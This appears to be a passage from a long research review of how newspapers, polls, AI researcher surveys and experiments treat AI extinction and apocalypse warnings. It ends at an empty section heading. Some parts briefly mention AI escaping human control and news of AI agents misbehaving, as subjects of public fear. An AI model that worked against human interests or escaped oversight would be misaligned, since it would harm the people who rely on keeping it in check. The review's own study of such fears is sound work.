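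Bleich and Star explain in *The Conversation* that they collected every article containing "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" that *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* published from 1980 to 2023. After they removed articles centred on religion or entertainment, 9,380 of the remaining articles mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI.

Until the end of the Cold War, the press linked nuclear war to the apocalypse more often than any other threat. Climate and disease had each overtaken it by the 1990s, and environmental fears dominated the next two decades. With COVID-19, almost three times as many articles linked disease to the apocalypse in the first four years of the 2020s as in the whole of the 2010s. AI was practically absent from this coverage through 2015, but in 2023 it passed nuclear war for the first time.

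The count cannot show whether a religious word turned secular, or whether its meaning narrowed or expanded, because Bleich and Star removed religious articles before they started. They also removed entertainment articles, which may account for some of AI's absence before 2015. In 1984, a newspaper was probably most likely to connect computers with the end of the world in a review of *The Terminator*, and the filter would have excluded such a review.

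The counts also include articles that mention AI and the apocalypse together without endorsing the connection, such as a column ridiculing the idea of a robot apocalypse. A single article can count for several dangers. The extinction statement of May 2023 named pandemics and nuclear war alongside AI, so a report on it that used the word "apocalyptic" could have counted under three headings, while a report that mentioned only "extinction" would not have counted.

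The overall growth of AI news makes the rise in 2023 harder to interpret. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) points out that coverage grew so much after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 that almost any AI topic would have taken up more space. Bleich and Star compare numbers of articles, which could have risen steeply even if the share of AI articles that mentioned an apocalypse had stayed the same or fallen.

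Bleich and Star treat their figures as an indicator of public fear, relying on research by Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka that found the media reflect public opinion more than they direct it. That research dealt mainly with Americans' views on important policy decisions, about which most people have some opinion of their own. It may apply less well to AI in 2023, which many readers were only beginning to hear about, partly from newspapers.

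### Headlines and alarm after ChatGPT

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 headlines about AI published in the British press between 1 January and 30 May 2023. The monthly total rose from 38 in January to 195 in May. They developed a set of themes from the headlines and assigned each headline to one of them.

| Theme | Headlines | Share |
|---|---|---|
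| Impending danger | 248 | 37% |
| Explanation or information | 173 | 26% |
| Positive capabilities | 89 | 13% |
| Negative capabilities, such as errors and misuse | 77 | 11% |
| Unclassified | 32 | 5% |
| A journalist tries out the technology | 28 | 4% |
| Humour | 24 | 4% |

More than a third of the headlines fell under Roe and Perkins's theme of impending danger, but not all of these were about the end of the world. One of their examples is a *Daily Mail* headline about robots putting a quarter of jobs at risk. Another, from *The Independent*, reports Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation". Roe and Perkins do not say how many headlines were of the second kind. Their sample also ends on the day the Center for AI Safety published the statement that put extinction on the front pages, so it misses most of the headlines about that statement.

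Danger was a common theme in newspapers of every political leaning. It accounted for half of the headlines in the *Daily Star* and 47 per cent in *The Times*, compared with about a third in *The Guardian* and *The Telegraph*. Roe and Perkins contrast this with an earlier study of 760 British articles, in which J. Scott Brennen found that right-leaning outlets wrote more about economics and national security and left-leaning ones more about discrimination and privacy. They acknowledge that five months of headlines may be too little to reveal such a political divide.

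There is some evidence that the tone of full articles changed too. Garvey and Maskal found no negative bias in *New York Times* coverage of AI between 1956 and 2018, or in a wider sample of news from 2017 and 2018. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* reports a shift towards a more cautious and "even alarmist" stance after ChatGPT's release. But a darker tone does not necessarily mean more talk of extinction, since the alarm may be about cheating in schools or false information.

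*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study, used human coders to sort articles by whether their core argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Most of the articles made no core argument about risk. After ChatGPT appeared, the number about short-term risks increased sharply, while the number about long-term risks grew more modestly. One article about long-term risks accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity.

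There is less research on other languages, but it suggests that their press uses the same imagery. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that journalists at *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* all compared AI with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. This finding does not show how often they made the comparison.

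Many computer scientists complain in private that reporters are obsessed with "killer robots". The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* acknowledges that such articles exist, some of them illustrated with a Terminator, but mainly criticises journalists for repeating the industry's promises too often. Both complaints can be true of the same newspaper, because a company's claim to have built something enormously powerful can be reported as a promise in one article and a threat in another.

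### Existential risk beside other harms

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives the end of the world its own category, which is necessary for comparing it with other worries. The researchers started with links to 1.2 million online articles in English from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept the articles they could download from national news outlets with a rating for political bias, which left 42,853 articles from 27 countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then identified 16,312 articles that described a harm, summarised each harm and assigned it to a category.

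| Category of harm | Share of articles reporting a harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category includes the destruction of humanity, AI systems that work against human interests, and a loss of control that leads to war. About 1,180 articles mentioned an existential risk, or 2.8 per cent of all the AI articles in the sample, including those that reported no harm.

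The theme was somewhat more common in Europe and the Middle East (9 per cent of the articles reporting a harm) than in North America (6.7 per cent). Right-leaning outlets raised it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent compared with 6.8 per cent). The highest figure, 23.1 per cent, was for right-leaning outlets in Oceania, but very few articles came from these outlets, and the percentage could mean as few as 3 out of 13.

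These numbers are less precise than they look. Allaham and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels for 1,060 of the harms with labels that two researchers had assigned by hand, and found that the model had put about 15 per cent in a plainly wrong category. The sample also leaves out articles behind paywalls, so it probably contains little from the three newspapers that Bleich and Star studied. But existential risk would still be a minor theme even if the true figure were twice as high.

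The choice of categories can change how risks rank. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos applied a different list of risks to 31,252 articles from six countries, published over the same period. Environmental harm had ranked last as its own category in their first list, but the new list combined it with socioeconomic harm, and the combined category ranked first.

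Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. Instead of using a list, they had a program place words close together if people used them in similar contexts, and then named the clusters that emerged. The cluster they named "Existential Risk" comes from Twitter, and the words nearest its centre are "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". Users evidently discussed the best and worst futures in much the same terms, as Moravec and Vinge had done.

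In the newspapers, a cluster named "Dystopia" consists largely of words for science fiction. Another, "X-risk Campaigns", contains "doomsday", but also "campaign to stop" and "autonomous weapons". These fit the movement to ban killer robots at least as well as a warning about extinction, so the label may be an overstatement. The clusters do not give a percentage of articles, so the study's results cannot be compared with the 7 per cent. The study shows that such language was a recognisable part of public discussion, alongside many clusters on other subjects, such as vacuum cleaners, cancer treatment, self-driving cars and venture capital.

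Anthis and colleagues also interviewed 44 people who worked with AI, some of them in both 2021 and 2023. The interviewees brought up harms including racial bias, environmental damage and the power of large technology companies. One software engineer said he stopped listening when anyone used words like "catastrophic". The researchers recruited the interviewees through professional events on LinkedIn and did not try to make the group representative.

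### One article, four results

Suppose a newspaper runs an article headlined "AI could wipe out a quarter of bank jobs". In the ninth paragraph, an economist says people should worry about unemployment and forget about a "robot apocalypse". Four of these studies would probably treat the article as follows.

| Study | What the researchers examine | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Roe and Perkins | The headline | Impending danger |
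| Bleich and Star | Any article with the word "apocalypse" that mentions AI | A link between AI and the apocalypse |
| Fast and Horvitz | Each paragraph about AI or robots | Job losses, and loss of control if one reader in three ticks it |
| Allaham and colleagues | The harms GPT-4o finds in the full text | Economic harm, but probably not existential risk |

These results can all be correct, because they depend on what each study sampled and searched for. Headline writers have only a few words in which to attract attention, so a sample of headlines will look more dramatic than the articles themselves. Determining how dramatic headlines affect readers requires experiments. Search terms matter just as much. A search for "apocalypse" finds only apocalyptic stories, which can then be compared only with one another. Anthis and colleagues searched for many terms, including "chatbot", "big data"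 and "self-driving car", and in a collection that wide almost any single fear will look like a small part of the coverage.

Human readers and language models also make different errors. Fast and Horvitz's workers agreed 70 per cent of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic, and a worker who is unsure may tick a box to be safe. A model can apply its instructions to thousands of articles without fatigue, but it can repeat the same misreading in all of them. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, tries to make such studies easier to compare. Researchers would still develop their own frames from the texts, but would group them under four shared headings: how an article explains the technology, how new the article makes it seem, how people use it, and whether it is good or bad. This would help researchers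 compare themes, but one might still count headlines while another counts paragraphs.

The count by Allaham and colleagues is the best guide to how common end-of-the-world framing is, because it covers full articles from many countries and separates existential risk from job losses. They found that the theme is a small part of AI news, far behind jobs, deception, privacy and bias. The older *New York Times* figures also suggest that it is a small part. But neither study measured prominence. Both counted a front-page article the same as one that hardly anybody opened, so the theme could have reached more readers than its share of articles suggests.

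The newest articles in any of these samples date from October 2024, so the counts include nothing about *AI 2027*, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* or Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist, all from 2025.

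## Surveys of what the public and AI researchers expect

In April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 39 per cent of American adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center said they were living in the end times. Pew questioned 10,156 people from a panel that it recruits by picking home addresses at random. Agreement varied widely by religion, from 76 per cent in historically Black Protestant churches to 63 per cent among evangelicals and 27 per cent among Catholics, but 23 per cent of people with no religious affiliation also agreed.

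People who agreed did not necessarily expect the end soon, since only one adult in ten thought Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime. Still, a vague expectation of the end was common before most people had used an AI chatbot, and polls about AI may partly reflect it.

### Who or what people think will end the world

The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues studied this expectation more closely in *End of world beliefs are common* (2026). After six pilot studies, they surveyed 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical, Jewish, Muslim or not religious. Of these, 28.9 per cent agreed the world would end in their lifetime (Felton, *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, 2026). The researchers deliberately included small religious groups, so the national figure may differ somewhat.

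Billet explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people meant human extinction by "the end", while others meant the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia. The 28.9 per cent therefore includes both senses of "apocalypse".

The questionnaire measured five beliefs about the end of the world: how near it is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much influence the person has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Human and divine causes have separate scales because a person can believe in both. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random, and said how severe it was, how much of it they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme action against it. The extreme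 actions were spending 10 per cent of national income on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* found that people who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risks as more severe and were more supportive of extreme action. People who thought divine forces controlled the end were less supportive. This fits the old difference between believers who can only prepare for God's judgement and people who hope to prevent a disaster. But people who expected the end to be good were also more supportive of extreme action, which puzzled the researchers. They may simply like drastic politics, and favour measures such as martial law for reasons unrelated to preventing a catastrophe.

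The study contains little about AI itself. The researchers grouped AI with disinformation under technological risks, and because this was one of five kinds of risk, only about 280 people would have read about it. The results are also correlational. The researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism and conspiratorial thinking, but another factor could still lead people both to expect the end of the world and to want drastic measures.

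### Polls on whether AI will destroy humanity

Pollsters have since asked directly about AI and extinction, and the results depend heavily on the question. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent said it was somewhat or very likely. Sixty-three per cent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. At least a tenth of the sample therefore thought it likely that humans would lose control of AI, but not that AI would destroy humanity.

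The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked a milder question and found a larger majority. Asked how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 38 per cent of people said very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. This total of 73 per cent is compatible with YouGov's 53 per cent, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent could be very concerned about it and still call it unlikely. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose AI agents, so many of the 73 per cent were probably not thinking of a machine takeover.

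Earlier that month, the firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults a similar question for Politico, with five answers graded by level of worry. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the three answers expressing the most worry, and 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reports the other two.

| Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Share | Share choosing this answer or a more worried one |
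|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant | 20% | 37% |
| Moderate | 26% | 63% |
| Very small | 15% | 78% |
| None | 7% | 85% |

A journalist could truthfully report that 17, 37, 63 or 78 per cent of Americans see a risk that AI will destroy humanity. Most headlines used 63 per cent, a figure that depends on how respondents understood the word "moderate". One person may take a moderate risk to mean 1 per cent and another 40 per cent, much as people who give a p(doom) may have different outcomes in mind.

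Americans who had voted for the left and the right in 2024 gave similar answers. In each group, 17 per cent thought destruction almost certain, though more people on the left called the risk significant (26 per cent, compared with 17 per cent on the right).

The Politico poll also covered Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, more than half of adults in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "destroy humanity", and the share was close to two thirds in the United States, France, Britain and Canada.

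A Russian survey of 1,800 adults in November 2026 asked about control instead of extinction. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reports that the question was whether fears that AI could escape human control were "more likely well founded or more likely exaggerated". This wording is fairer than most because it offers a sceptical answer as well as a worried one. Even so, 59 per cent chose one of the two "well founded" answers and 31 per cent one of the "exaggerated" ones. Concern rose with age, from 49 per cent of people under 30 to 68 per cent of those over 60. In Billet's American sample, belief in the end of the world generally fell with age. The countries and questions differ too much for a proper comparison, but the opposite age patterns are a small reason to doubt that fear of AI is just a general expectation of doom.

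### Why AI can worry most people and still rank low

The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger rules on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people ranked the use of AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. It also reports that around 60 per cent of people in various polls, including Seismic's, say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

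An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 600 of 1,000 survey respondents say they are concerned about losing control of AI. The survey then asks everyone to name the most important problem facing the country. Of the 600 concerned people, 250 name war, 200 unemployment, 140 climate change and 10 AI, and none of the other 400 respondents name AI. So 60 per cent of the sample are concerned about losing control of AI, but only 1 per cent consider AI the main problem. The first question lets people express concern about AI without weighing it against other problems, while the second makes them choose one. Politicians can safely neglect a concern that so few people put first.

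Trippenbach and colleagues also write that both experts and the public consider catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. The YouGov poll from the previous month found the opposite for the American public. The Trippenbach survey is better evidence of how AI ranked in mid-2025 than of how likely people thought a catastrophe was.

AI may have risen in importance since then. In June 2026, GZERO Media (2026) reported a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. But this survey covered more countries than Seismic's and asked about the future, when people might expect AI to matter more than it does now, so comparing the two results does not show whether concern has risen.

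Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears could also wrongly suggest a sudden rise in fear of AI. Two fears about AI entered its top ten in April 2026, but Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* explains that this was the first year the researchers asked specifically about AI. About 52 per cent were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics, and about 50 per cent that it would harm the economy. Neither fear was about extinction. Fear of corrupt officials ranked first, at 61 per cent.

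### What AI researchers expect

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, which has repeatedly questioned people who publish at leading AI conferences. In several rounds, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers took part, about 15 per cent of those AI Impacts contacted. Because so few responded, the result could be too high if worried researchers were more likely to answer, or too low if they were tired of the subject.

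Wording also affected the researchers' answers. In 2023 one group gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Another group gave a median of 10 per cent for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. If a few words can double the median, the 5 per cent figure is a rough indication of concern and should not be treated as a measurement of the risk.

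AI has also advanced considerably since 2023. In a newer but much smaller survey, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible, and 8 per cent found it not at all plausible. Many of them had come to see Good's intelligence explosion as a near-term concern, and 26 per cent thought that AI could already improve itself in this way.

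Nearly half of the same researchers expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long term, compared with 29 per cent who expected a bad one. Most thought the greatest dangers came from how people would use AI and from its effects on society. With only 103 responses, each percentage could be off by about ten points even if Cybernews had chosen the respondents at random. A "major risk" is also much broader than extinction, so the difference between the 30 per cent and the older 5 per cent does not show that researchers have become six times as worried.

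### Why people who know the subject disagree

Survey percentages do not show the reasoning behind people's answers. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for that reasoning in interviews from April 2018 to March 2026 on the Lex Fridman podcast, an American show whose guests include AI researchers and company heads.

They used language models to extract the guests' conclusions about AI and sort the premises behind each into five kinds: current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The models compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all, and classified 82 per cent of the pairs as having conclusions that really conflicted. They then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two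 speakers settled all their other differences.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. The guests talked about current facts more than anything else but seldom disagreed over them. They disagreed about what AI will be able to do and what will follow from it.

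The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they would still disagree about the danger from AI if they shared every other moral belief. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can develop defences along the way, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks that keeping a superintelligence safe for ever would require software that never contains an error, and that humanity would get no second chance. More generally, the optimists on the podcast tended to see AI as something that engineers design, while the pessimists thought its abilities and goals could emerge without anyone planning them.

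The pattern was different for AI companions. Only about a quarter of the opposed pairs really conflicted, and questions of value, such as whether comfort from a machine counts as human connection, seemed to matter more. The sample was too small to confirm the difference, but the result suggests that the method does not produce the same answer for every subject.

*Why They Disagree* may still underestimate the role of values. People often leave their values unsaid, and the models had to infer 42.5 per cent of the value premises from the rest of the argument. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they did not check the later judgements about where speakers disagreed. One host also chose the podcast guests, and a technical interview encourages guests to explain mechanisms. A similar study of churchgoers or trade unionists might find more conflict over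 values.

If Koçak and colleagues are right about the experts, evidence about how AI systems behave could in principle narrow the disagreement, but arguments about whether extinction would be bad would not. However, the study recorded the reasons people gave in public, which may not be what first led them to their views. For example, someone can become afraid of AI after watching a film at twelve and later learn a good causal argument for the same fear.

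### Whether the warnings produced the belief

The American polls of September 2026 came soon after a burst of alarming news. According to SmarterArticles, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Public First began its interviews for Politico five days later and found that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, but YouGov had already found a majority almost a year earlier. Because the two polls used different questions, comparing them cannot show whether the warnings added to that majority.

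Even if a survey asked the same question before and after the warnings, a change in the answers could have several explanations. AI systems became more capable in the meantime, and news of AI agents misbehaving could frighten people who had heard nothing about an apocalypse. People who were already worried may also have paid more attention to the warnings. Researchers who studied the television film *The Day After* in 1983 had a similar problem, because many viewers and non-viewers changed their minds at the same time.

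The pollsters' questions also frame AI as a threat to humanity. A person who has never connected AI with extinction hears the words "destroy humanity" and has a few seconds to pick an answer. That answer may be sincere, but it does not show that the person believed it before the poll or will remember it afterwards. Everyday behaviour does not reveal much more. In the YouGov poll, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, but this does not show that the fear is shallow. One person who gives up a chatbot does nothing to prevent extinction, so even someone who is really afraid has little reason to stop using it.

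Only experiments that decide at random who hears a warning can show what the warning adds.

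## Experiments on how people respond to extinction warnings

A warning that AI may kill everyone is a fear appeal, a message that tries to change attitudes or behavior by describing a threat. Psychologists had studied fear appeals for about seventy years, mostly on subjects such as smoking and vaccination, before anyone tested extinction warnings about AI. They had developed a theory of when such messages work.

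### Threat and efficacy

Early research suggested that warnings meant to frighten people can fail. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach described three defensive reactions in 1953. People may let their attention wander, turn against the person warning them, or protect themselves by forgetting the message or playing down the danger.

A later theory, the extended parallel process model, is meant to predict when people will react defensively. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that the reaction depends on how people judge the threat and efficacy, which covers whether the recommended action would work and whether they are able to take it. People who see a serious threat try to control the danger if they also see an effective remedy, for example by having a vaccine. If they see no remedy, they try to control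 their fear instead, by avoiding the message, rejecting it or minimising the threat.

Extinction warnings about AI describe the most severe threat possible, but their remedies are weak by this standard. Almost anyone can write to a legislator, but it is much harder to believe the letter will help stop companies in several countries from building a superintelligence. The theory therefore predicts that people will tend to avoid a warning that offers no remedy, and are more likely to act if it comes with one they believe in. On this view, the effect of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on readers depends as much on its claim that governments can still stop the technology as on its claims about the danger.

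Researchers disagree about how often fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which opponents say that such messages trigger defensive reactions and succeed only in rare cases. The largest attempt to settle it was a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, by Dolores Albarracín and colleagues. It combined 248 samples from experiments conducted between 1962 and 2014, with more than 27,000 participants, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015).

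On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. This means that a randomly chosen person who had seen a fear appeal would score higher than one who had not about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect. The effect was larger when fear appeals included a statement about efficacy, as the theory predicts, and when they recommended doing something once instead of repeatedly. But Albarracín said there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire". Fear appeals that offer no remedy may therefore have only a weak effect, but not a harmful one.

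Attitudes are also easier to change than behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the fear appeal made no difference.

Reactions to *The Day After* do not fit the theory neatly either. After watching the film, people felt less able to help prevent nuclear war but more inclined to join anti-nuclear activities. They may have felt they ought to do something even if it would not help much.

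### What frightening climate messages did

Climate change is a better comparison with AI than smoking is, because no one person can remove the danger. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one of these or to a control group that read a passage of literature. Participants then reported their beliefs about climate change, which policies they supported, and whether they would share climate information on social media. They could also do a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed.

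One of the 11 treatments tried to make people feel negative emotions about climate change. It had the largest effect on sharing, raising it by 12.1 per cent compared with the control group, but it also appeared to reduce the number of trees people earned. This may be partly because the treatments that reduced tree planting took the longest, leaving participants with less time or patience for the task.

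The effect on policy support depended on how strongly people already believed in climate change. Among those with low to moderate belief, up to about 65 on a 100-point scale, the negative message appeared to reduce support for climate policies. The average participant started at about 86, so the overall results are weak evidence about doubters. If people respond to AI warnings in the same way, an alarming article could spread widely among people who are already worried while making sceptics less willing to support regulation.

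Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 per cent, and worked at nearly every level of initial belief, but it did not increase tree planting. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested letters that participants read as if they came from the future. These stirred participants' emotions but did not make them more likely to act. Both experiments suggest that it is easier to change people's opinions or feelings than to get them to do something that takes effort.

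### Testing the distraction hypothesis

Critics of extinction warnings often argue, as a *Nature* editorial did in 2023, that talk of AI-caused extinction reduces concern about the harms AI does now, such as biased decisions and false information. If this distraction hypothesis is true, people who have just read about extinction should take present harms less seriously than people who have not.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, meaning they published their hypotheses and plans in advance, so they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results.

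The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read headlines about the existential risks, present harms or benefits of AI, or to read no headlines. Those who read headlines saw five, each with a short opening text. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

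Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on capability, likelihood and impact. Capability meant how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Likelihood meant how probable the outcome was within ten years, and impact meant how significant it would be if it happened. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group.

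| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
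| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies. With that many tests, three or four unadjusted P values would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

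The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In Study 1 they made people think AI was more capable of causing such harms, which is the opposite of what distraction would do. Perhaps any bad news about AI makes all of its dangers seem more real.

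The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the rated impact of present harms in Study 2. Its adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance. The fall was not trivial, at nearly 5 per cent of the ten-point scale, compared with 6 or 7 per cent of the five-point scale for the main effect on existential risks. But when Hoes and Gilardi measured impact again with more people in Study 3, the fall did not reappear. The published figures imply that the Study 3 result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A fall as large as the one in Study 2 therefore looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

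Study 3 also differed from Study 2 in ways that could have hidden a distraction effect. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. In Study 2 each person rated only one statement from each category, while in Study 3 they rated all of them. Rating a whole list of statements about AI's present harms would draw people's attention back to those harms, whatever headlines they had read before.

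People in every group of Study 3 rated existential risks as less likely than present harms, and they rated AI as less capable of causing existential risks than present harms. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about present harms. That goes slightly too far, because a person can think a disaster unlikely and still worry about it. Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms and benefits, which is strange because a catastrophe for all humanity would be far worse than biased software. Many may have given high ratings to anything that sounded important.

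The experiments tested only how a single set of headlines affected people's answers shortly afterwards, not the effect of reading such headlines every week for three years. The distraction hypothesis is also partly about institutions. Newspapers' front pages and parliamentary committees' hearings have room for only so many subjects, so extinction could crowd out others there even if no individual reader became less concerned about them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about AI policies and gave some participants a chance to sign a petition, but they report neither result in the text of their article.

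In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". This statement is more careful than the article's title and fits the evidence better.

### Longer texts and the choice of words

People become more worried after reading full stories about AI risks, as they do after reading headlines alone. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one version of a story about AI risks. Concern rose after every version.

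Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, studied more specific opinions. Between January and May 2026, they gave one group of Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. One passage suggested that AI might soon be as powerful as nuclear weapons. They kept the answers of the 97 people who passed a reading test.

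After reading the packet, people took a more negative view of AI's effect on society. Their answers were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had shifted as if they had not. People also became less confident that testing could make AI safe. Their views on whether AI would replace workers hardly changed, and the result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive. This last result is surprising because the packet was about catastrophe, but a sample of 97 people may have been too small to detect a modest change.

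The loss of confidence in testing is the closest thing here to a measure of hopelessness. According to fear-appeal theory, this loss is a bad sign for anyone who wants readers to act, since safety testing is one of the main proposed remedies. However, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone received the two sets in the same order. If the second set invited more doubtful answers, confidence would have seemed to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable because they asked that question in the same form both times.

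The Doomsday packet was a side test in a larger experiment about wording. The other 718 participants read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read the same about "the mechanisms behind them". Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to people's opinions. Hou and colleagues suggest that readers respond more to a text's content than to its style. They did not compare a religious description of extinction with a plain one, so the word "apocalypse" could still have an effect of its own.

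*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, a German study, does report that wording affected trust. Its 862 participants read a news-style article about AI as a source of scientific information. They trusted AI more if the article emphasised progress instead of risk, and more still if it used machine-like language. Hou and colleagues measured opinions about responsibility, jobs and safety, and such opinions may depend less on how human a machine sounds.

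### The message test that put extinction last

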